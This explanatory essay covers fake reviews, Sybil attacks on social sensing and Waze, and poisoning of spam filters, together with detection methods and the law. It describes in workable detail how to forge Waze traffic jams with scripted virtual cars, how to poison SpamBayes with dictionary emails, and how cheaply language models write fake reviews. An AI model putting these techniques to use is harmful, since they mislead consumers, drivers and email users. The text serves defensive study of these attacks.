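Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, filters out reviews it finds suspicious but still lets the public read them. This allowed Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, to compare filtered and unfiltered reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews. The researchers tested their classifiers on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so guessing would score 50%.

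| What the classifier used | Commissioned hotel fakes | Yelp hotels | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 88.8% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer behaviour | no data | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | no data | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Restricting the Yelp hotel data to four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, as in the original experiment, raised the best text-based result only to 67.6%. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the classifier on the commissioned fakes and tested it on Yelp reviews, its accuracy was between 52.7% and 54.9%, barely better than chance.

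To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two kinds of review. The commissioned fakes and the genuine TripAdvisor reviews used noticeably different vocabularies. Yelp's filtered and unfiltered reviews used nearly the same vocabulary, though the filtered ones overused a small set of words such as "us", "feel", "nice" and "price". Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the people paid a dollar to write fakes knew little about the hotels and had no reason to care whether anyone believed them, whereas someone who fakes reviews for a living, or for their own restaurant, knows the subject and has a reason to be convincing.

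The behavioural classifier used the author's record rather than the wording of the review being classified. It had five measures: the most reviews the person had posted in one day, the share that were positive, their average length, how far their ratings were from other people's, and how similar the reviews were to one another. Three quarters of the people with a filtered review had posted at least six reviews in a single day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three in a day. Removing any one measure lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

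An accuracy of 86% overstates how well the classifier would work in practice. On the restaurant reviews, the best classifier caught about 87% of the filtered reviews and wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. Most of its flags are correct when there are equal numbers of each, but Yelp had filtered only one restaurant review in seven. If the same error rates held on that mixture, Yelp would have left about half of the flagged reviews alone. An operator could reasonably give flagged reviews less weight before training a system on them, but deleting them all would exclude many customers' opinions.

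### Accounts that act in step

Someone who posts one original, moderately worded review a day will look normal on most of these measures. But a person who sells reviews has to review the clients' products, and if several accounts serve the same clients, their lists of products will overlap. Graph methods treat accounts and products as points and each review as a line from an account to a product, then look for groups of points with unusually many lines between them.

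CopyCatch, which researchers from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published in 2013, also uses timing. It searches for groups of users who liked the same Facebook pages at about the same moments. It is unremarkable for one person to like twenty pages, but if several hundred accounts like the same twenty, and each page gets all of their likes within a few hours, the accounts are unlikely to have acted independently.

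FRAUDAR, which Hooi and colleagues published in 2016, does not use timestamps and is designed to detect fraudulent accounts that try to blend in with genuine users.

1. Give each review a weight of 1 / ln(d + 5), where *d* is the total number of reviews that the product has. A review of an obscure product therefore counts for more than a review of a bestseller.
2. Calculate a density score for the whole graph, which is the total weight of the reviews divided by the number of accounts and products.
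3. Remove the account or product whose remaining reviews have the smallest total weight, and calculate the score again.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, then report the group that had the highest score along the way.

Suppose that 1,000 honest customers have each reviewed four of a shop's 20 bestsellers, so that each bestseller has 200 reviews. Ten fake accounts have each reviewed the same five obscure products, which have no other reviews. Without the weights, the honest group would have a density of 4,000/1,020, or 3.9, and the fake group 50/15, or 3.3, so the method would report the honest customers. With the weights, each review of a bestseller counts for 0.19 and each review of an obscure product for 0.37, so the honest group scores 0.74 and the fake group 1.23. The procedure removes the honest customers first, because each has a total weight of only 0.75, and then reports the ten accounts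 and their five products.

Fake accounts that also review bestsellers to look normal do not lower their group's score, because the score depends only on the reviews inside the group, and those stay the same. Hooi and colleagues also prove that the reported group is at least half as dense as the densest group in the graph.

Fake reviewers can hide better by using more accounts. If 50 fake accounts each review one obscure product, the products get the same 50 reviews, but the group's score drops to 0.34, well below the honest customers' score. Phone verification for the 40 extra Amazon accounts would cost less than five dollars in total. The method can also flag innocent groups. Ten readers who have reviewed all five books by a little-known poet form the same pattern as the ten fake accounts.

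### Nobody has a reliable answer key

To measure how well a screening method works, a researcher needs reviews known to be fake and others known to be honest. Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso observe in *Fake Opinion Detection* that most studies have no verified real-life examples to test against. Ott, Cardie and Hancock note in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) that few scholarly studies had tried to measure the share of fakes.

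Copied reviews represent only the fakers who did not rewrite their text. Commissioned reviews have a known origin, but the Yelp experiment shows that they may bear little resemblance to the fakes on a working site. Many researchers have therefore used a platform's own filter to decide which reviews were fake, although Yelp admits that its filter makes mistakes.

Because of this choice, a classifier that agrees with Yelp 86% of the time may be good at finding fakes or good at imitating Yelp's filter. Any fake that the filter missed counts as honest, so a classifier that catches it is scored as wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter relies on reviewers' behaviour. If so, a behavioural classifier will naturally agree with it, even about honest people whom both misclassify. The researchers defend the filter by pointing out that the people it catches behave abnormally, but this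 assumes that abnormal behaviour is a sign of fakery, which the experiment was supposed to test. The filter also disproportionately affects people who post rarely and have few contacts on the site, as many ordinary customers do.

The low scores for text are easier to interpret than the high scores for behaviour. If the commissioned fakes had been typical of the fakes on Yelp, a classifier trained on them should have found some of Yelp's fakes, even if the labels from Yelp's filter were fairly noisy. It found hardly any more than guessing would have. Either the filter is close to useless or the two kinds of fake are very different, and the differences in behaviour make the first explanation less likely.

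### How sellers buy reviews

The best way around the problem is to watch people buy reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio did this by joining private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A seller posted a product, and a member bought it on Amazon, left a five-star review, and got the money back from the seller. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales on Amazon.

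He and colleagues found that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. After a purchase, the average rating and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. To test whether the reviews increased sales, the researchers used a period when Amazon temporarily changed its policy on fake reviews, and concluded that manipulation had a large effect. When sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the reviews had mostly helped sell poor products and misled buyers. If sellers had been buying reviews to get good products noticed, later customers would have had less to complain about.

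This trade avoids several defences. The reviewer is a real person with one account, so there are no Sybil accounts to find. The reviewer has the product and can describe it accurately. The purchase is also real, so the review can carry a verified-buyer label. A shop that trains a recommender only on verified purchases would still include these reviews.

It has a weakness, though, because only so many people join such groups and they keep reviewing the same sellers' products. In a second paper from 2022, He, Hollenbeck and three colleagues used their direct evidence of who was buying reviews to test whether the network of products and reviewers could reveal the buyers. The products with bought reviews clustered closely in that network, and the clusters identified buyers of fake reviews accurately, even when the method had no labelled examples to learn from. This is better support for graph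 methods than any comparison with a platform's filter. But the finding applies to sellers who recruit from a shared pool of reviewers, and an owner who asks a dozen relatives for five stars would probably leave no such cluster.

### Machine-written reviews

*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) notes that the expense of hiring people to write fake reviews had typically limited the practice to large campaigns. Software removed most of that cost. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao and colleagues trained a small language model on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp, which took about three days on one computer. The model wrote reviews one character at a time, and a second program replaced the food words to suit the restaurant, so a review of a Japanese restaurant could be reused for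 an Italian one.

An existing kind of text filter, trained on reviews that Yelp had filtered, caught 58% of the most convincing machine-written reviews, but more than four in five of the reviews it flagged were genuine. A plagiarism check set to let through 95% of genuine reviews also let through 96% of the machine-written ones, because the model composed new sentences instead of copying old ones. Human readers caught only 16% of the most successful fakes. Readers who took the fakes for real rated their usefulness at 3.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.28 for genuine reviews.

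Yao and colleagues proposed a defence that compares two language models, one trained on known machine-written reviews and the other on genuine ones. Each model estimates the probability of every character in a new review from the characters before it. The system flags the review if the model trained on machine-written reviews predicts it better. When trained on 120,000 known fakes, the system caught more than 97% of fakes, and more than 97% of the reviews it flagged were fake. With only 1,000, a score combining these two measures fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

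The defence relied on small models being unable to reproduce all the fine detail of human writing. The paper argued, reasonably for 2017, that a model large enough to do so would be too expensive for all but the richest attackers. By July 2024 OpenAI charged $0.0006 per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) of output from GPT-4o mini, a far better model. At that price, a million reviews of 33 words each, the average length on the review site Trustpilot, would cost about $26 to write, whereas Ott and colleagues had paid $400 for 400 reviews.

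Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and language models could still tell fake reviews from real ones. They had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 reviews of household goods, with instructions to vary the length, keep the tone casual and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They mixed these with 25 Amazon reviews and showed the full set to 288 British adults. The participants were right 50.8% of the time and recognised only 36% of the fakes. Seven language models scored between 35.6% and 50%, with Grok-3 reaching 50% by calling every review real.

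These results are better evidence about readers than about screening software, because the seven models had not been trained for the task. The sample of fifty reviews was also small. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a specially trained model did well where people struggled, but also studies in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model. The 25 "real" reviews were a random sample from Amazon, so one or two may also have been fake.

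Detectors do much better on longer text. Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, combined an existing detector with measures of subjective language, such as evaluations and expressions of doubt. The combination caught 98.5% of machine-written academic peer reviews while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. These reports, which researchers write on each other's papers, run to several hundred words and so offer far more evidence than a three-sentence product review. Fake reviewers also have every reason to disguise their text, and *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which also deals with peer reviews, warns that most studies overstate how well detectors work because they test them only on text that no one tried to disguise.

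Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not reliably identify fake reviews. Removing everything it flagged would delete reviews by honest customers who used a chatbot to tidy up a complaint or write in a second language, and would leave fake reviews that people typed by hand.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of machine-written fakes without trying to identify individual fakes. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, of which 40% were unverified, meaning Trustpilot had not linked them to a confirmed purchase or experience. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. If the new models made faking easier, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones.

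The average unverified rating fell slightly, by 0.017 stars relative to verified reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, about one review in 300, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, rather than price cuts, accounted for the change. Lerman and colleagues think some firms were probably attacking their competitors, but they add that Trustpilot may just be better at removing false praise than false criticism.

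Another possible explanation is that better chatbots encouraged genuinely angry customers to write. The researchers expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but found no significant change in similarity or length. And as the trade on Amazon shows, a verified purchase doesn't guarantee an honest review, so the comparison group may also contain fakes. The study is good evidence that new models affected what appeared on Trustpilot, but weaker evidence about who was responsible.

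### What platforms remove and what the law forbids

Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, a figure that has stayed fairly steady from year to year, according to Lerman and colleagues' summary of its transparency reports. Automated systems find about 82% of the removed reviews by looking for unusual or coordinated activity and suspicious wording. The removal rate covers only what the filter caught, so the amount of faking may have been steady too, or it may have grown without the filter catching the increase. The British government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, including reviews that real people write for a reward. Yelp filtered about 14% of the reviews in the Chicago study. These figures come from different sites and use different definitions, so comparing them is little help in estimating how many fakes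 get through.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, which took effect that October. The rule forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including AI-generated reviews. It also bans paying for a review on condition that it be positive or negative, which covers the refunds that He and colleagues observed. A business can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation if it knew, or should have known, that the reviews were false. The rule does not make a website liable for merely hosting other people's reviews.

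In December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies that it thought might have broken the rule. The letters carry no fine, but they make it harder for the companies to claim later that they didn't know. The rule is most effective against businesses with a name and an address in the United States, and much less so against a seller who recruits reviewers from abroad under a brand name that is easy to replace.

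## Crowd reports compared with sensor readings, from 2012

Researchers who study fake reviews rarely have a reliable record of which reviews are fake, but some reports from the public are easier to check, such as whether a road is blocked or a filling station has fuel. *Social sensing* is the collection of such observations from people and their phones, much as an engineer collects readings from a network of instruments. Engineers have good methods for handling faulty instruments, and researchers have tried to adapt those methods to reports from people.

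### One bad thermometer and ten false ratings

Suppose five thermometers in a room read 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 85 degrees. Their mean, 33.0, is useless, but their median is 20.1. An engineer could also discard the 85 as an outlier and average the rest.

The median works here because the good thermometers agree closely. As long as fewer than half of the readings are false, the median stays within the range of the accurate ones. Somebody could tamper with the fifth thermometer to make it show any number, and the median would still lie between 20.0 and 20.1.

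This guarantee is nearly useless for star ratings. In the earlier example of 40 ratings spread evenly from one star to five, adding ten fives moved the median from 3 to 4. The new median is within the range of the honest ratings, but that range covers every rating the site allows. Removing outliers does not help either, because the fives are one point from the new median and the honest one-star ratings are three points from it. An outlier rule would remove those honest ratings first.

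### People have no data sheet

Manufacturers calibrate thermometers against a reference and publish their expected error, but nobody does this for the users of an app. *The Age of Social Sensing* (Wang, Szymanski and colleagues, 2018) sorts the errors in people's reports into random slips such as typing mistakes, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, biased interpretations, and deliberate deception. Only the random slips resemble instrument noise. Two people who watch the same street fight may report that the police restored order or that they attacked peaceful demonstrators, depending on their politics. Even neutral descriptions have no fixed scale, since "very tall" means different heights to different people.

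A steady bias is less of a problem, because an engineer who knows that a thermometer always reads two degrees high can subtract two. In *Using Humans as Sensors*, Wang, Amin and colleagues suggest that people also exaggerate in predictable ways, so a system with enough information about its contributors could correct for it. They recognise that this would not work on people who behave reliably until the system rates them as trustworthy and then start submitting deliberately false reports.

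Averaging reduces errors only if the errors are at least partly independent. If *n* reports each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than ten. Instruments can share errors too, for instance if the afternoon sun falls on all five thermometers. But people also repeat what they hear from each other, which working instruments don't do.

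A website's operators know how many accounts it has but not how many people are behind them, whereas an engineer can count the thermometers installed in a room. Even if the operators could confirm that an account belonged to a real person, they would not know whether that person saw a flooded street or heard about it from someone else, as *Using Humans as Sensors* points out. People may also have a reason to lie, which thermometers do not.

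A thermometer reading and a person's report that it is raining both describe something that has a true value. *The Age of Social Sensing* contrasts such a report with "John is a great president!", which has no agreed truth for an algorithm to recover.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

*Truth discovery* takes conflicting reports and estimates together which claims are true and which sources are reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common answer among the top results was 29,035 feet, but the correct one, 29,029, came from Wikipedia. Counting votes would therefore give the wrong answer. Giving more weight to reliable sources could fix this, but the system isn't told which sources are reliable.

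Wang, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing*, proposed a method for reports of problems such as litter or potholes. Each person either reports a problem at a place or says nothing about that place. The method has three kinds of unknown number:

- *a*, for each person, is the probability that they report a place that really has the problem.
- *b*, for each person, is the probability that they report a place that does not have it.
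- *d* is the share of all places that have the problem.

A careful observer has a high *a* and a low *b*. If a person's *a* and *b* are equal, their reports carry no information. The method starts with rough guesses for all these numbers, then alternates between two steps.

1. **Estimate the claims.** For each place, calculate A, the probability of the observed pattern of reports and silences if the problem is real. This is the product of *a* for everyone who reported the place and 1 − a for everyone who didn't. Calculate B in the same way from the *b* values, for the case where there is no problem. The probability that the problem is real is then dA / [dA + (1 − d)B].
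2. **Estimate the people.** Each person's new *a* is the sum of these probabilities over the places they reported, divided by the sum over all places. The new *b* is the same calculation using the probabilities that there is no problem. The new *d* is the average probability over all places.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation. It finds values for the unknowns that make the observed reports more probable than nearby values would.

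In simulations with 2,000 reported problems, half of them real, the method estimated people's reliability more accurately than four earlier methods and accepted fewer false reports. In a simulated park where a tenth of the 1,500 places along the trails were littered, it found more of the litter than the alternatives, by around 20% once enough people had visited.

Wang and colleagues then tried the method on more than 600,000 tweets from New York during Hurricane Irene in 2011. They took the highest-scoring tweet of each hour and found all ten of the media-reported events they looked for. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they chose the ten events themselves and did not say how many of the other top tweets were false. Some of the matches were also loose. For example, they counted a forecast that the hurricane would move up the East Coast as found because a tweet said there was a hurricane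 on the East Coast.

The 2012 method treats reports as supporting one another and cannot represent a direct contradiction. *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Conflicting Observations in Social Sensing*, by Wang, Kaplan and Abdelzaher, extended it to people who contradict each other.

### Why colluding accounts look reliable

The calculation of A and B multiplies the probabilities for different people, which is correct only if those people report independently. Suppose a town has ten street corners, with potholes at corners 1 to 4. Three honest drivers each report corner 1 and a different two of the other three potholes, so two drivers report each of corners 2, 3 and 4. Three Sybil accounts all report corners 5, 6 and 7, where the road is fine.

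Everybody has reported three corners out of ten. Following the 2012 paper's starting rule, set each *a* to 0.3 and each *b* to half of that, and let *d* start at 0.5. The method then gives these probabilities of a pothole:

| Round | Corner 1 (3 honest reports) | Corners 2–4 (2 honest reports each) | Corners 5–7 (3 false reports each) | Corners 8–10 (no reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
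| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

After the first round, the Sybil accounts look slightly more reliable because all of their reports have three supporters, while most of the honest drivers' reports have two. The second round gives the Sybil accounts' reports more weight, which makes the accounts look even more reliable. By the fourth round, the method rates the Sybil accounts as almost always right and the honest drivers as almost always wrong. The method would have found the four real potholes if there had been no Sybil accounts, or only two.

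The method rates the honest drivers as less accurate because each of them missed something different. Independent observers rarely agree perfectly, but accounts with one owner can, and the method can attribute perfect agreement only to accuracy. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues assumed that everyone was right at least half the time, reasoning that nobody would gain by lying more often because a system could then reverse their reports. But that requires identifying the liars, and here the method has identified the wrong people.

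Li and colleagues note that most truth discovery methods start by weighting all sources equally, so the result may depend on whether the majority is right.

### Allowing for people who repeat each other

Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that people copy one another, so they removed retweets from the hurricane data. *Using Humans as Sensors* instead accounts for copying in its calculation. It treats a Twitter user as possibly dependent on anyone they follow or have retweeted. If Sally has made a claim and Bob, who follows her, makes it too, the method bases the probability of Bob's tweet on how often he and Sally make the same claims. That probability is the same whether the claim is true or false, so Bob's repetition adds no support for it.

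The researchers tested this on 12,931 tweets about fuel shortages after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They checked the 150 highest-scoring claims by hand, and the new method did nearly 20% better than the one that assumed independence. The new method also ranked opinions and slogans lower, which the team had not planned. People tend to pick up opinions and slogans from accounts they follow, whereas several strangers may independently notice that a filling station is open.

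The best test used trusted reference data. Thirty of the top claims were about whether a particular filling station had fuel on a particular day, and the researchers checked them against records from volunteer spotters and credit card purchases. Twenty-nine were correct. This is much stronger evidence than the ten news events, but it covers only claims that the method had already rated highly, so it doesn't show how many true claims the method missed.

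Ignoring repetitions wastes information if people sometimes check before they repeat. *On Source Dependency Models for Reliable Social Sensing* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2016) therefore estimates four probabilities for each person instead of two. Two describe how often the person makes true and false claims that nobody they follow has already made, and the other two describe how often they repeat true and false ones. If Bob repeats true claims far more often than false ones, his repetitions count as evidence. Yao and colleagues report that this method consistently beat the earlier one on Twitter data from 2015.

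They also calculate a limit on how accurate any such method can be. Even the best possible estimator, knowing every person's four probabilities, would sometimes be wrong, because a false claim can attract the same pattern of reports as a true one. In their example with three sources, it would be wrong at least 27% of the time.

*Joint Inference on Truth/Rumor and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2020) also looks for the users who started each rumour, alternating between that search and estimating truth and reliability.

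These models work best against gossip, which leaves traces in follows and retweets. The owner of three Sybil accounts doesn't need to make them follow or retweet each other, so a network built from those links would show the accounts as unconnected. *Using Humans as Sensors* leaves collusion and Sybil attacks to future work and suggests filtering out such accounts beforehand, so the operator still has to solve the screening problem.

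Li and colleagues describe another approach, which looks for copying in the reports. Sources that make many of the same mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. This should catch the Sybil accounts in the pothole example, but only if the system has identified their reports as mistakes, and by the fourth round it has classified them as true. But if the town sends somebody to look at corner 5, it will know of one mistake that all three accounts share. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve truth discovery.

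### Trust scores for phone users

In *mobile crowdsensing*, people collect data with their phones, such as noise levels or photographs of road damage. Restuccia, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing*, explain that a phone's sensors may be faulty, uncalibrated or tampered with, and that its owner may leave it in a noisy place or take a blurred picture. Some participants also cheat to earn a payment with little effort. Many systems therefore give each user a reputation score based on past contributions and use it to filter out unreliable reports. Gheyas and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which good contributions raise a user's score and a higher score gives later contributions more influence.

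The simplest score is the percentage of a user's readings that were true. Truong, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Evaluation Mechanism for User Recruitment in Mobile Crowd-Sensing*, consider this too crude. They also criticise recruitment schemes that would fail if a malicious user uploaded good readings to be chosen and then sent false ones. In their system, each person who requests data builds up a record of experience with each contributor, based on the quality of their data. The system combines everyone's experience of a contributor into a reputation, then uses both the requester's own record and the reputation to decide whom to recruit. In a simulation with honest and malicious users, this produced better data than two other recruitment schemes and identified malicious users.

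All such scores require a way to judge the quality of each contribution. If the system judges a reading by how well it agrees with other people's readings, Sybil accounts can raise one another's scores, as in the pothole example. Checking readings against the truth would avoid this, but Gheyas and colleagues note that the truth often can't be observed in real time. A traffic report is useful for perhaps half an hour, and the jam may have cleared before anyone checks the report.

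### Forged cars on Waze

Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, combines human reports with sensor readings. Drivers tap the screen to report an accident or a police car, and the app automatically sends the phone's position so that Waze can calculate traffic speed. The automatic readings can also be faked. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel sent false GPS positions to Waze, which made the app show a traffic jam that didn't exist. According to Restuccia and colleagues, the fake jam lasted for hours and caused thousands of motorists to change their routes.

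Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied such attacks in detail in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. They ran Waze on software that imitates a phone, which let them supply any position. To avoid misleading real drivers, they chose remote roads in the middle of the night and stopped if another Waze user came near.

A single imitation phone could report any kind of event at every place tested. The event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". The attacker could prevent this early removal by using another imitation phone to thank the first for its report. Google Maps, which used some of Waze's data, also displayed the false accidents and roadworks without checking them.

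Forging a traffic jam was just as easy on an empty road. One virtual car moving below a certain speed was enough, and on a highway with a 65 mph limit that speed was 40 mph. On a busier road, the attacker has to outweigh the real drivers. By sending groups of fast and slow virtual cars past the same point, Wang and colleagues worked out a formula that accurately predicted the speed Waze would display:

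displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) / total number of cars

If ten real drivers pass at 65 mph and five virtual cars at 10 mph, the plain average is 47 mph but the formula gives 59. Like the median of the thermometer readings, the formula reduces the effect of a minority of odd values. Because it favours the majority, it protects the map only while most of the cars are real. With five real drivers and ten virtual cars at the same speeds, the plain average is 28 mph and the formula gives 16.

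Creating enough fake cars to form a majority took little computing power. A laptop could run only about ten full phone emulators, so the researchers worked out what messages the app sends to Waze and wrote a short program to send the same ones. A single server could then run 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processing power, and one script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. The researchers simulated all 1,000 cars driving at 15 mph along a highway in rural Texas. A traffic jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed there throughout the hour-long test.

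Waze receives a phone's position in a message, and a program can fake that message as easily as a person can write a false review. Reported positions can therefore be false even if the GPS receivers in real phones are accurate. Encryption does not solve the problem, because the attacker controls the phone and the app at one end of the connection.

Waze also can't discard reports just because they contradict each other. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could then disable the service wherever they liked by sending contradictory data.

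### Proving that two phones met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on virtual cars being unable to physically meet real ones. When two phones appear to be close together, Waze would tell one to broadcast a random string of characters as a Wi-Fi network name, and the other would have to report the name back. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

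Each successful test links two accounts, and over time the links form a network. An attacker can claim that all of their virtual cars have met one another, but can link them to real drivers only through phones the attacker physically carries. The SybilRank method then looks for accounts that are poorly connected to the rest. It starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks at known addresses, and calculates how likely a short random walk along the links is to end at each account. After adjusting for the number of links each account has, it treats the accounts with the lowest scores as suspect.

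The researchers simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual cars, with ten trusted points. When the attacker carried only one real phone, the method ranked a randomly chosen virtual car below a randomly chosen real user more than 98% of the time, even after that phone had made 50,000 links to real drivers. The attacker needed about 500 real phones, and a lot of driving, to reduce the ranking to guesswork. Without the defence, an attacker could run 1,000 false accounts on part of one server.

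These figures depend on a simulated pattern of meetings between drivers, because the researchers had no suitable public data on real ones. Someone who drives mostly on empty country roads would have few chances to make links and might look suspicious. The defence is also least useful on such roads, where an attacker needs only one virtual car, because it detected groups of 20 less reliably than groups of 100.

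In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of a walk through Berlin with 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart, all running Google Maps. The video shows the map marking the nearly empty streets in red, as if there were heavy traffic. Unlike the virtual cars, the phones did not need to report false locations.

Weckert's 99 phones were real, and they presumably reported their positions accurately as they moved slowly along the street. Google's error was to infer many slow cars from many slow phones. A Wi-Fi test would not have exposed the trick, since every phone really was on the street. Google could limit the influence of such phones by counting those that stay within a metre of each other as one vehicle, without judging whether they are genuine. An attacker would then have to space the phones farther apart for each to count as a vehicle.

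### When an instrument can check a person

Most differences between people and instruments are therefore differences of degree. Phone sensors are often uncalibrated, and instruments can share errors. The operator of a server that receives a GPS trace may know no more about its sender than about the author of a comment. An instrument has no motive to deceive, but its owner may, and can falsify a temperature reading by holding the thermometer over a kettle.

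Questions that have a true value differ in kind from those that don't, whether a person or a sensor answers them. A driver or a camera can establish whether there is a queue at a filling station, but not whether a film is good. A site that applied truth discovery to questions of taste would do harm by treating people with minority tastes as unreliable. Li and colleagues mention methods that allow the answer to differ between users, but one person's answer is then no longer a simple check on another's.

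An instrument can check a person's report if it measures the same thing, at the right place and time, and if the person cannot control its readings. Rashid, Wei and Wang (2021), in *A Survey on Social-Physical Sensing*, describe systems that do this with drones. Software finds reports of a fire on social media, and a drone flies to the address with a camera and a heat sensor. The drone's readings confirm or refute the report and help the system filter out unreliable users. A drone cannot search a whole city, so the system uses people's reports to decide where to send it.

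Sensor readings can sometimes verify part of a review. A phone's location history might show that a reviewer never went near the restaurant, but it cannot show whether the food was good, and an attacker could forge it. Similarly, developers of language models can check human raters against a trusted signal on questions that have a right answer.

Checks cost money, so an operator can usually afford only a few. If an account lies in a fifth of its reports, checking ten of those reports at random will expose at least one lie 89% of the time. Random checks work much less well if the attacker spreads the same lies over hundreds of accounts that each report once. The operator would then do better to check places that many new accounts have reported, since one visit can test all of their reports.

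## Spam filters and chatbots taught by the public, 2008 to 2022

Spam filters learn from emails that people have already sorted. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an outsider could ruin such a filter by sending spam that recipients correctly marked as spam.

### Making ordinary words look like spam

The target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

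score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter moves the scores of rare words slightly towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message.

Suppose an office has trained the filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "photocopier" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and two of the spam messages, so its raw score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary, and the staff mark them all as spam. The word is now in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 40% of legitimate mail and 4% of spam also starts at 0.09, but rises only to 0.13. Most words are rare, so the attack makes a legitimate message about the photocopier contract look like spam.

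Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on real emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. These attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Emails containing the 98,568 words of an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings. People who lose a third of their legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off, and then they see all the spam.

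The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. If the filter learned from only the first few hundred words of each message, the attacker would have to send far more messages.

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can use much shorter emails. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam that mentions a rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to hide the rival's bid. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack emails for each, correctly guessing 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

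Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. The first tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters on 20 messages, with and without the email, and compares how well they classify 50 others. In a preliminary test, adding a dictionary email reduced correct classifications of legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. But the defence missed the emails aimed at a single message, because that message had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50.

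The second defence lets the filter adjust its cut-offs between spam, unsure and legitimate after each round of training. Legitimate mail never ended up in the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail.

### False reports at Gmail

Spammers who open their own accounts can also deliberately mislabel messages. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge quantities of spam as "not spam", and that there were at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many accounts were involved or whether any of the attempts worked. The report is still valuable because most evidence of manipulation comes from researchers attacking their own copy of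 a system.

People also use feedback to punish others. In 2017, a group of 4chan message board users tried to lower the score of the news channel CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to use Google to eliminate a competitor, and advises designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

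Bursztein recommends several countermeasures:

- **Limit each user's share of the training data.** The operator can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight.
- **Compare the new model with the old one.** The operator can run both on the same traffic before the new one takes effect, and see how many decisions change.
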